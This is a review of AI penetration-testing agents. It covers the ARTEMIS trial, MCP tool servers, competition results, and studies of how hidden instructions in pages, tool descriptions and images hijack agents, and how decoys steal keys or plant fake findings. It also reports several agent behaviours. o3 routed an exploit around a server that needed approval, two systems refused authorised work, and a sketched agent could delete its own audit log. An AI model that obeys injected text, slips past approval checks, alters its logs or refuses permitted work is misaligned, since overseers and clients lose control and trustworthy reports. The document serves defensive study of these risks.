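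| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 / 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

Working in parallel helped ARTEMIS follow up at least one lead that a human dropped. P2, one of the strongest humans, noticed a directory server in the early scan results and made a note to look at it later, but never did. ARTEMIS tended to start a subagent on such a lead as soon as it appeared, and it found that the directory was open to anonymous users.

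But ARTEMIS usually reported a weakness and quickly moved on, while the best humans used it to get further into the network. Eight of the ten humans found that they could take remote control of a Windows machine through a device with a graphical web interface. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands and struggles with graphical interfaces, reported only minor misconfigurations on the same device. The humans gave up on an old management server because their modern browsers wouldn't load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a text-based tool.

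To test whether ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities for lack of skill, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four of them. It found each of them at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a promising pattern than exploiting it. For a supervisor, the hard part is therefore deciding what to delegate and when a subagent should keep going.

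### What the scoring rewards

The ranking depends on a formula that Lin and colleagues devised for the trial. Each valid finding earns points for technical complexity and for severity:

total score = sum over findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

Technical complexity combines two ratings from 1 to 10: D for how hard the weakness is to detect and E for how hard it is to exploit. The complexity score is D + E if the tester exploited the weakness, or D − 0.2 × E if the tester only verified that the conditions for it were present. The severity weight is 8 for a critical finding, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational.

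For a finding with D = 5 and E = 5, a tester who exploits it earns 5 + 5 = 10 points, and one who only verifies it earns 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4. If the finding is critical, the totals are 18 and 12.

The formula therefore favours difficult attacks carried through to the end. The human participant P4 submitted 13 findings, all valid, and had the highest severity score, yet came fourth. The published ratings imply that P4 exploited at most three of the 13. If P4 had exploited them all, the complexity score would have been 89 instead of 21.8, and P4 would have won by more than 40 points. By severity alone, P4 would have come first and P1 fourth. The mixed version of ARTEMIS would still have come second, so its placing doesn't depend on the complexity points.

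Lin and colleagues chose this emphasis to measure skill, and they acknowledge that ordinary penetration testing favours easily exploited weaknesses. Clients have good reason to put those weaknesses first, because more criminals can exploit them. A default password on an important server deserves attention before a flaw that takes an expert days to exploit. Exploiting a weakness on a live system can also cause damage, so a client may be satisfied with good evidence that the flaw exists and prefer that the tester stop there. In the example, stopping there would lower the score by six points.

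False findings don't reduce the score. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS submitted five findings that earned no points, one a duplicate and four invalid. Three of the four invalid findings concerned the same kind of web application, so the triage module let through variations on one mistake. In a real test, the client's engineers would have had to investigate every one. The formula also leaves out how hard a weakness is to repair, although Lin and colleagues rated this for each finding and a client would surely want to know it.

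### One model in three scaffolds

Three of the systems in the trial used GPT-5, so their scaffolds can be compared with the model held constant. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex scored 38.6, and CyAgent, a single-agent scaffold that researchers had used for hacking benchmarks, scored 19.4. The subagents in ARTEMIS are modified copies of Codex, so comparing the first two scores comes close to comparing Codex with and without a supervisor.

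The supervised version did better, but it also worked for much longer. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS used its full ten hours. Some of the gain may come from the rule that starts a new session whenever the supervisor would otherwise stop. A single agent restarted in the same way, with a summary of its earlier work, might have closed much of the gap. Lin and colleagues did not test this and list such comparisons as future work.

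The 42-point gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the models. But the mixed version had both different subagents and a changing series of supervisors, so either a stronger model or a greater variety of models could explain the gap.

The advantage of ARTEMIS disappeared on short puzzles. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had not expected a gain, because ARTEMIS adds no hacking knowledge to the model and a puzzle on one machine requires little coordination.

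Three other systems in the trial found nothing. Incalmo had done very well in laboratory networks but stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task graph. The other two refused the task even though the university had authorised it, so their scores of zero don't measure how well they can attack.

### What ARTEMIS cost, and how far the trial goes

The GPT-5 version cost $291.47 for its 16 hours, or $18.21 an hour. The mixed version, which came second, cost $944.07, or $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 an hour Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. Their abstract reports the second place and the $18 rate within a few lines of each other, so a reader could easily think both belong to the same version.

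The agents' cost per valid finding looks somewhat lower than the humans'. At those hourly rates, ten hours of work comes to about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed one. The ten humans had 69 valid findings, counting repeats, which at $60 an hour is about $87 per finding. These averages count trivial and critical findings equally, and the agents' figures include only what the model providers charged. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to shut them down, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The watchers saw no agent leave the scope, but a client who wanted the same protection would have to pay for it.

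The trial is still among the most realistic comparisons available, and Lin and colleagues point out most of its limits. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the results don't show how far anyone would have got against defenders trying to stop them. The sample is also too small for statistical tests. For example, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS outscored half of the humans, but it beat the best of that half by only 53.2 points to 53.0.

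The developers of ARTEMIS also designed the scoring and ran the trial. They say in an appendix that they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing its behaviour with P2's attack on the same network. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from a strong human's approach to the network it was being tested on. The models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher in both ARTEMIS and the simpler scaffolds.

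### Five additions to divided systems

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, presented at EMNLP 2025, Huang, Dave and colleagues tried to identify what systems that split work among modules lack. They gave the same practice tasks to three such systems and to three models working alone. The divided systems completed between 25.9% and 52.1% of the subtasks. Two of the single models did better than all of them, with GPT-4 completing 72.7% and Claude 64.6%, while Gemini completed 35.9%.

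Huang and colleagues then describe five additions. A shared memory keeps earlier results available to every module. Structured messages carry one module's output to the next. A check before each tool call stops the system from repeating finished work. Adaptive planning reorders the goals after a failure, and monitoring lets the system react to network events in real time. The table gives the reported gain from each addition, in percentage points.

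| System | Baseline | Shared memory | Messages | Check before tool use | Adaptive planning | Real-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

For each system, the baseline and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate experiments would rarely produce that total for even one system, let alone all three, because two additions would sometimes fix the same failure and some failures would survive all five. More likely, the researchers assigned each failed subtask to the addition that should have prevented it. If so, the table classifies failures and doesn't show that a system with all five additions would complete every subtask.

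Huang and colleagues attribute the largest share of failures to planning in two of the systems and to poor communication between modules in the third. But a separate breakdown in the study is a reason not to blame too much on the division of work. When systems got stuck in loops, the researchers traced 68% of the cases to instructions that never told the model when to stop, and only 22% to modules that didn't share information.

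No divided system quite matched GPT-4 on its own, even with the single addition that helped it most. PenHeal with adaptive planning came closest, at 72.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the divided systems, since Huang and colleagues had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, but it does show that splitting the work can leave a system performing worse than a capable model with a simple loop.

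### When several agents beat one

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison on small targets. It compares three arrangements of GPT-5 on 30 of the XBOW web challenges: a single agent, an agent with an evaluator that could send back poor actions before they ran, and an agent with both an evaluator and a planner. Each arrangement attempted every challenge three times, and each solved 19 of the 30 at least once. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19, with one attempt at each challenge. It could start subagents but rarely did.

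The extra roles did make the results steadier. The number of challenges solved on all three attempts rose from 12 with the single agent to 16 with the planner and evaluator. The average cost per challenge also fell, from $0.90 to $0.59, because the agent wasted fewer steps on hopeless ideas. But the time rose from under 6 minutes to over 15, because the roles take turns.

No arrangement solved the 11 remaining challenges. Some needed a browser, which none of the agents had. In 7 cases the planner failed to recognise the vulnerability, and an evaluator that uses the same model is unlikely to detect what the planner missed. One challenge required several actions at almost the same moment, which should suit parallel subagents. Claude Code could have started some, but it never identified the timing requirement.

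For a single application, one capable agent is a reasonable default, and a planner or evaluator is worth adding if the client wants repeatable results. Several agents should do best on a large network with many separate leads, when the test is too long for one session. The ARTEMIS trial supports this, but less firmly than its scores suggest, because no single agent had the same ten hours. The case for using several agents is weakest for a long attack in which each step depends on details from the one before, because those details can be lost at every handoff. Incalmo's laboratory results suggest that a shared record outside the models can help with such attacks, provided that the fixed structure around it still works on a real network.

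## How agents reach tools through MCP servers, and how inputs can mislead them

An agent can affect a network only through its tools. Early agents had their tools built in, so developers had to change the agent itself to add or update a scanner (Ezetta and Feng, 2025, *PentestMCP*). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, separates the tools from the agent. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools in the standard's format, and any scaffold that supports MCP can use them.

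### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the team with the isolated test server puts its banner reader behind an MCP server. When the agent starts, the scaffold connects to the MCP server and requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the MCP server returns a name, a plain-language description and an *input schema*, which lists the fields a call must contain and the kind of value each accepts. The banner reader's schema has a field for the target's address and another for the port, which must be a whole number from 1 to 65,535. The scaffold copies the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's input.

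The model uses the description to decide whether the tool suits the task, then writes a call with the address and port filled in. The scaffold passes the call to the MCP server, which may run on the same machine or elsewhere. The server checks the call against the schema. If the model has written "eighty" for the port, the server returns an error that the model can use to correct the call. Otherwise, it runs the banner reader and returns the output, which the scaffold adds to the model's input.

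The model's input now contains text from whoever wrote the tool's description as well as text from the target, and either can mislead the agent. The tool's output may also leave the client's network, because an outside company often runs the model. *Using MCP Agents for Penetration Testing*, a guide by a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, advises testers working in a client's cloud accounts to ask which model provider the client will accept.

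### Where the checks can sit

Rules are easiest to put in the prompt, but they are also weakest there. The consultant at Bishop Fox told the model not to send destructive requests, but calls this "an unreliable method" and recommends also enforcing the rule in a proxy, a program that the agent's web traffic passes through on its way to the target.

The scaffold can hold a tool call until a person approves it. The MCP server can check the address in a call against a list of authorised targets, record the call, and omit dangerous tools. The server in *PentestChain* (2026), a research system, offers eleven tools. Its scan tools accept only targets from a list that the operator fixes at the start, and the server adds every call to an audit log. It omits "write/execute" tools, although one of the eleven runs exploits.

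An address check in the MCP server applies only to what the model entered in the tool call. A web page within scope might redirect the tool to another company's machine, and the check wouldn't detect it. A firewall or proxy between the tools and the network can block that connection regardless of what the call contained.

The model can't alter a check that runs in separate code unless one of its tools can reach that code. A tool that runs arbitrary commands may remove this protection. If the tool runs on the same machine as the checks, with enough privileges, the agent could edit the list of targets, delete the log or connect to the network without going through the MCP server. The list and the log should therefore be stored where the agent's tools can't change them.

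MCP servers can also attach warning labels to their tools, but these may not help much. Bishop Fox shows a listing in which a tool that reports progress on the test plan has the same label, "destructive, open-world", as tools that scan whole networks. A scaffold that asked for approval before using any tool with this label would constantly interrupt the tester.

### What PentestMCP offers an agent

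PentestMCP, which Ezetta and Feng released in October 2025, is a set of four MCP servers with ten tools between them. They cover four classes of task:

- scanning and fingerprinting, which means finding live machines and the software on them
- enumeration, which means listing the files, directories and users that a service exposes
- scanning for known vulnerabilities
- exploitation and what follows it

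Seven of the ten tools are on the exploitation server. They let an agent search for an exploit, read about it, launch it and control the sessions it opens.

Ezetta and Feng tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two flaws from 2017, one behind the Equifax data breach and one that the WannaCry ransomware used. The models identified the flaw in seven of the eight cases and exploited it in four. Because both flaws are so well documented, the results mainly show that the connections work.

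In a separate run, GPT-5 left out a required field when it tried to launch an exploit. The server returned an error that named the field, and the agent looked up the exploit again and sent a call that worked. GPT-4o sent a call that fitted the schema but contained code for the wrong type of processor, an error that checking the fields' format would not catch. OpenAI's o3 did not use the exploitation server. It wrote its own exploit and delivered it through the general web-request tool. The attack succeeded, and even a team that required human approval for every call to the exploitation server would not have been asked to approve it.

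### Typed tools or a free command line

A typed tool has named fields that each accept a fixed kind of value. This makes scope easier to enforce, because the target address is in a known field. On a free command line, the address could be anywhere, including inside a script the agent wrote earlier. Typed calls are also easier to read in a log. A tool that always runs the same scan gives the tester a predictable result, unlike Claude Code's erratic scanning in the CheckMate experiments.

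An agent with only typed tools can do only what somebody thought to build, and real networks contain software that nobody planned for. Developers often restore some flexibility by adding a general command tool or a free-text field, but either one weakens the checks. PentestMCP's network scanner, for instance, is only partly typed because it takes a target and a line of free-text options. Each tool's description also takes up space in the model's input, and the server in Bishop Fox's example offers 34 tools.

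### STRIATUM-CTF

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition agent built around typed tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the planning, and six MCP servers supply the tools. Three servers analyse programs. One runs a debugger, one takes compiled programs apart, and one calculates which input would make a program reach a given point. The fourth server handles reconnaissance, which the system restricts to approved programs and address ranges. The other two give access to files and to a general command line.

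The system's schemas reject malformed calls and calls that name a nonexistent tool or option. A correctly formatted call with the wrong memory address still goes through, and the agent has to discover the error from the result. The general command tool has few constraints, so most of this protection applies to the typed tools.

In a controlled study, Hugglestone and colleagues varied how much written guidance the agent received. The agent attempted 15 challenges three times at each of four levels of guidance, for a total of 180 runs of up to an hour each. A person typed "Continue" about every ten minutes but gave no hints.

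| Guidance | Lines of text | Successful runs (of 45) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 55 | 35 | 77.8% |
| With lessons from earlier sessions | 1,478 | 37 | 82.2% |
| With attack templates | 1,976 | 38 | 84.4% |
| Everything | 4,147 | 39 | 86.7% |

Chance could easily produce the steady rise (p = 0.71). One challenge, which the agent solved only with the full guidance, contributes three successful runs to a net gain of four. On another, the agent succeeded in all three runs with the tool definitions alone, but in only one with the full guidance. The agent solved nine of the 15 challenges in every run, so those challenges couldn't reveal a difference between the conditions. On the other six, its success rate rose from 44% to 67%, but 18 runs per condition are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

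The experiment doesn't test whether typed tools help, because all four conditions used the same ones. Hugglestone and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a comparison in which the same model gets the same programs through a raw command line. They also didn't log individual calls, so they can't say how often the schemas rejected one. Their notes record a failure that a schema can't prevent. A server accepted a valid call but never responded, which used up the rest of the run. A time limit on each call would stop a stalled call from doing this.

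The researchers entered STRIATUM-CTF in a live four-hour competition at Florida State University on 15 November 2025, some weeks before the controlled study. More than 30 teams registered, and 22 solved at least one challenge. STRIATUM-CTF won with 215 points. The next two teams scored 205 and 200, and the rest scored below 135. The organisers wrote the challenges for the event, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers have ties to the university course behind the competition but did not write the challenges.

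Hugglestone and colleagues say that the win shows feasibility but does not show that the agent is better than human experts. Its opponents were students, most of whom had taken that course. The agent won a single event by ten points, which is worth about one typical challenge, since it earned 215 points from 26 challenges. In the controlled study, its results varied between runs under identical conditions on 5 of the 15 challenges. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the model is no longer available.

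### Errors and traps in the tool servers

Several of the servers in STRIATUM-CTF came from the open-source community, as is common. A tester who installs such a server runs a stranger's program near the client's passwords and puts a stranger's text into the model's input. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) sorts developers' mistakes into six classes. It covers office and cryptocurrency tasks, so the penetration-testing examples in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

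| Error | What the developer did | Possible result in a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Description used as policy | Put an order in a tool's description, such as where to send results | Someone changes the description, and the findings go to a stranger |
| Permissive schema | Let a sensitive field accept any text | A scanner accepts an address outside the scope |
| Cross-tool forwarding | Let one tool's output flow unchecked into a tool that sends or writes data | A client's password ends up in an outgoing message |
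| Image-to-tool leakage | Checked ordinary text but not text extracted from images | Words in a screenshot determine the agent's next target |
| Missing audit logs | Kept no record of calls and their contents | Nobody can establish which machines the agent touched |
| Unvalidated inputs | Relied on the model to restrict itself | A misled agent attacks the payroll database on the exclude list |

Hao and Tan tested how attackers could use such mistakes by hiding instructions in tool descriptions, adding malicious servers to the agent's set, or placing instructions in images. They counted an attack as successful only if the recorded calls linked the attacker's text to a forbidden action. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs. Images worked best (38.7%), followed by malicious servers (34.5%) and tool descriptions (22.6%). The four models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two other small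 OpenAI models, and none had hacking tools, so these rates are a poor guide to a current penetration-testing agent.

Hao and Tan then repaired the servers, which took an average of 27 lines of code each. Their code checker had found 29 faults before the repairs and found none afterward. When they ran the attacks again, the success rate fell from 33% to 0% in the email task and from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency task, but rose from 8% to 25% in the document task. With 36 runs per task, the rise may be due to chance, but it shows why a team should test a repaired server by running it.

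They also propose a new kind of bill of materials. An ordinary software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, much like the ingredients on a food packet. It wouldn't reveal that a tool can send data to any address in the world. Hao and Tan's version also records each tool's description and input fields, marks the dangerous fields, and notes whether the tool reads protected data or performs privileged actions. It includes the server's validation and logging too. From these entries it calculates a score:

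residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

A server's exposure is a weighted count of its sensitive features, and its control coverage is the share of that exposure that its safeguards cover. Residual risk is the exposure multiplied by the share left uncovered. The repairs to the email server left its exposure at 14 and raised its control coverage from 0.25 to 0.70, so its residual risk fell from 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 to 14 × 0.30 = 4.2.

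The score calls for caution because Hao and Tan set its weights by hand. The document server's residual risk fell from 15.75 to 5.40, yet this was the task where attacks succeeded more often after the repairs. The automatic checks based on the bill of materials are also weak. In an evaluation, they caught all 12 real errors but raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without errors, which is only slightly better than flagging every case.

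The record may be more useful than the score, since a team can compare two versions of a server and see what changed. A server can alter its tools after a team has approved them. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the open internet, checks for this by requesting each server's list of tools twice and comparing the two lists. Servers that aren't malicious can also have ordinary software flaws. *MCPGuard* (2025) warns that they typically pass whatever the model writes directly to the underlying program, so an attacker who influences the model may be able to run commands on the tester's machine. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, one of the protocol's official tools.

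### Hostile text from the target

In a *prompt injection*, an agent reads data containing text that it wrongly treats as instructions. This works because a model takes in its instructions and its data together and can't reliably tell them apart. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), prompt injection can change which tool an agent chooses, what it puts in a call, or how it interprets earlier results. In a penetration test, the agent might therefore launch an exploit when it should only scan, send a client's password to a stranger, or report a vulnerable server as safe.

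An AI office assistant faces the same problem, but a hijacked assistant can usually do less damage. A penetration tester's agent may hold the client's credentials and programs made for breaking into computers. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that existing guardrails were designed for chatbots, on the assumption that a person supervises a single exchange, the input is trusted, and the output is only text. None of these assumptions holds in an autonomous penetration test.

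Misleading inputs are a bigger problem in penetration testing than in office work. An AI office assistant can safely ignore any command it finds in a web page, but a tester's agent is supposed to look for strange text and try things out. The target may contain misleading input even when its owner has authorised the test. A real intruder may already control one of the client's machines, and members of the public can often post text on the client's website. The client's security staff may also have set up honeypots, decoys meant to attract and expose intruders.

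Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether web pages could hijack CAI, an open-source hacking agent from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. They had the agent examine a web server whose pages contained hidden instructions. They tried 14 variations ten times each and hijacked the agent in 128 of the 140 attempts, after about 20 seconds on average. In their detailed example, the agent mistook the hidden instructions for evidence of a vulnerability and prepared to exploit it, which would have given the attacker control of the tester's machine. The scaffold had labelled the page as data, but this didn't prevent the hijacking. The researchers suspect that the model took the label as a sign that the text was trustworthy.

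Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then isolated the agent's commands, filtered incoming pages, and checked what the agent tried to write or run. With these guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But the test used the same 14 variations, and some of the filters look for specific patterns, so the result is weak evidence that the guardrails would stop an attacker who tries something new. The researchers also describe the protection as fragile.

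Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested a wider range of systems. They built a website with one real vulnerability and one decoy page. The decoy adapted its replies to each agent's behaviour and eventually tried to obtain the agent's API key, the secret code that gives its owner paid access to a model. They ran eight penetration-testing agents with two models each, three times per combination, and the decoy captured a key in 9 of the 48 runs. It succeeded in five of CAI's six runs, even though CAI's prompt told the model to inspect replies for malicious content. The other four captures came from an open-source agent called pentestagent. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the 2025 guardrails were on, so the experiment isn't a direct test of those guardrails.

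Agents resisted in two ways. In three of the scaffolds, Claude models recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Another agent, Strix, runs its attack tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so the key would have been safe even if the model had been deceived by the decoy. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because no agent ran with both Claude and the DeepSeek models that leaked their keys. Two other agents with the same DeepSeek models lost nothing, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Still, a sandbox has the clear advantage that a client can have it inspected before the test and needn't rely on the model's judgement.

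An attacker can also corrupt an agent's report without hijacking the agent. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake secrets in web applications and diverted any visitor that behaved like an attacker to an isolated copy of the site. They tested this on ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Despite instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and had no working exploit in 20 of those. Five of its reports labelled one planted item a decoy but presented another as real.

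In about half of the runs, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real site stayed intact. A penetration-test report based on such a run would describe the theft of data that never existed. Filters against prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because a fake password contains no instructions. To catch the error, someone has to check the finding against the real system.

Decoys can also draw an agent away from the machines it is meant to test. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90% of its commands at decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none with them. The model is old and ten trials are few, but a client who read "no weaknesses found" after such a test would not know that the agent had barely examined the real machines. Agents can spot decoys if their operators know what to warn them about. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an agent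 that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it did not.

Model developers now train their models to resist prompt injection, and some publish test results, but the tests don't necessarily cover hacking. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan attacked the model in 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal-assistant work. A model could resist injection in such sessions and still fail in a job that requires it to probe suspicious text.

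The agent's own account is also a poor way to tell whether someone has hijacked it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which one scoring rubric gives the highest score to attacks where the agent hides the injection and presents the harmful command to its user as a helpful step. Anyone who relies on an agent's report therefore needs a record, made outside the model, of what the agent did and what it read.

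## What hacking competitions show

In hacking competitions, the organisers decide what counts as a success, so we can check an agent's results without relying on its own report. Since 2025, companies and researchers have entered agents in many competitions and publicised their ranks. But a rank means little unless we know who else competed, how long they played, and how much people helped the agent.

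### Formats and flags

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the jeopardy format, which most competitions use. Every team gets the same set of puzzles, such as a program to take apart, a recording of network traffic or a vulnerable website. A team that solves a puzzle recovers its flag and earns points based on the puzzle's difficulty. The team with the most points wins, and time often breaks ties.

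In an attack-and-defence competition, each team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable services. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026), a post for the security company OtterSec, explains that the organisers score the game in short rounds. In each round, a team earns points for stealing rivals' flags and for keeping its own services running, so it has to fix the flaws in those services without breaking them. In a related format, king of the hill, organisers repeatedly run the teams' bots, patches or strategies against each other and award points by current ranking.

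A flag is objective proof and easy to check, because a program verifies it and no judge has to decide whether a weakness is serious or a report is convincing. But it proves only that the team obtained one secret string, which earns the same points whether an agent worked alone or a person directed every step. Points also measure skill only roughly. In one competition, the agent CAI earned 400 points in under seven minutes because the flag was stored as readable text in a program file.

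### CAI's year of competitions

Alias Robotics makes CAI, the open-source agent that was easily hijacked by hidden text on web pages in the company's own tests. The company entered CAI in five jeopardy competitions in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), all from Alias Robotics, report the results in *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* and call such competitions "a solved game" for well-engineered agents. Alias Robotics sells subscriptions to CAI's main model, so it benefits from this conclusion.

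| Competition | Teams | How long CAI played | Best reported rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 3 hours | 6th, after 3 hours | 21st (1st among AI teams) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 3 hours | 22nd, after 3 hours | 859th |
| Dragos OT (industrial systems) | over 1,200 | 24 hours | 1st, after 7–8 hours | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 24 hours, spread over 60 | 14th | 21st |
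| NeuroGrid (AI teams only) | 155 | 43 or 48 hours (the paper gives both) | 1st, from hour 6 | 1st |

CAI's result in Cyber Apocalypse shows how much a rank depends on when it is recorded. The event lasted 72 hours, but Alias Robotics stopped CAI after three, when it had 30 of the 77 flags and stood 22nd. The other teams could keep playing, and by the end CAI had dropped to 859th.

Neither rank compares CAI fairly with the other teams. The early rank favors CAI, because a human team with three days to play may start late or spend the first evening on a hard puzzle. The final rank compares three hours of work by CAI with up to three days by everyone else. Alias Robotics would have had to leave CAI running to find out where it really ranked.

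The longer runs suggest CAI would have slowed down. In the Dragos competition, CAI led after seven to eight hours but scored its last points at 20.3 hours. Its makers paused it at 24 hours, but by then it had gone almost four hours without scoring, so the pause can't be the only reason five teams passed it. In Pointer Overflow, CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only 14 more in the rest of its 24 hours of work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless project that it would have reached the maximum score about 80 hours after it started, only 20 hours after it stopped. This seems optimistic, since the remaining challenges were presumably the ones CAI found hardest.

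Two claims about CAI's speed are also weaker than they look. The first is that CAI reached 10,000 points in the Dragos competition 37% faster than elite human teams. That figure compares CAI's scoring rate with the average of five teams, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach that score. Without that team, the advantage is about 18%. CAI beat the fastest human team to 10,000 points by only ten minutes. The second claim is that CAI worked 20 times faster than human teams at NeuroGrid, but the team used for that comparison, 0ca, was another entrant in the AI contest.

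CAI solved an impressive 19 of 20 challenges in one event and 32 of 34 in another. People can steer CAI while it runs, and the paper gives no count of how often they did. The results still support the claim that a well-equipped agent, perhaps with some help, can solve most jeopardy puzzles quickly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves warn that such wins don't guarantee equivalent results on real systems.

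### NeuroGrid and the number 3.2

The training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid from 20 to 23 November 2025 and also let human-only teams attempt the same 36 challenges. Its March 2026 briefing for heads of security, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, analyses the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the agents throughout, so the results describe people working with AI.

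Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge, then averaged the 36 ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 4% of AI teams and 0.5% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average to 5, even though the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

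Many of the human teams were also barely in the contest. Only 441 of the 958 solved anything, compared with 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, which is a ratio of about 1.7. (This is a good reason to distrust claims that an agent beat some large percentage of the field in an open competition.)

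The advantage also shrank among better teams:

| Teams compared | Solve-rate ratio, AI-assisted to human-only | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The speed ratios compare median solve times among the teams that solved each challenge, so they exclude time spent on challenges that teams never solved. The overall figure is also in some doubt. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams. Both report that the best AI-assisted teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

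If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, the last row compares about 6 AI-assisted teams with 48 human ones, so one unusual team could noticeably change the comparison. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Every AI-assisted team failed to solve the same three challenges. The AI advantage was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones.

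In NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box describes as a controlled comparison, all teams had the same challenges and time limit, but they chose whether to use AI. Teams able to connect an agent to the competition's tools may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with, and the analysis can't separate that from the effect of the AI. Hack The Box also sells training in working with AI, which the briefing tells readers to invest in.

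### More agents among the best teams

Hack The Box ran another competition in 2026, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, in which agents played on the same teams as people. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, as did 33 of the top 100. In total, 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts.

Hack The Box says that its data don't establish that agents got those teams to the top. Strong teams may simply adopt new tools earlier. The agents' direct contribution was also small, with 2.7% of the accounts and 4.6% of the points. Their share of points probably understates the use of AI, because it wouldn't include flags that people found with a chatbot and submitted from ordinary accounts.

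Teams also solved challenges sooner. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from 2 to 15. Because the challenges and the competing teams also changed, these trends can't show how much AI contributed.

ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) mixes up the two competitions. It lists the 3.2 and 1.69 ratios, and the 36 challenges against 32, among the results of the 2026 benchmark, but they all come from NeuroGrid. They therefore describe the agents of November 2025 and can't be used to compare AI-assisted teams with others in 2026.

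### Agents on their own against students

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what people contribute. They held a 24-hour competition at an American university, with 17 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers also ran each of four agent scaffolds with three Claude models on the same puzzles, without human direction.

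The best of these 12 combinations scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees and needed about a fifth of the humans' cumulative working time.

The students' assistant and the autonomous agents both used language models, but the students often got much worse results. Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague prompts and missing context. As the deadline approached, many teams handed whole puzzles to the assistant, and less experienced players sometimes repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. An agent working alone doesn't need a person to describe the problem or copy back the result of each command. This helps explain why human oversight can raise or lower a score, depending on who provides it.

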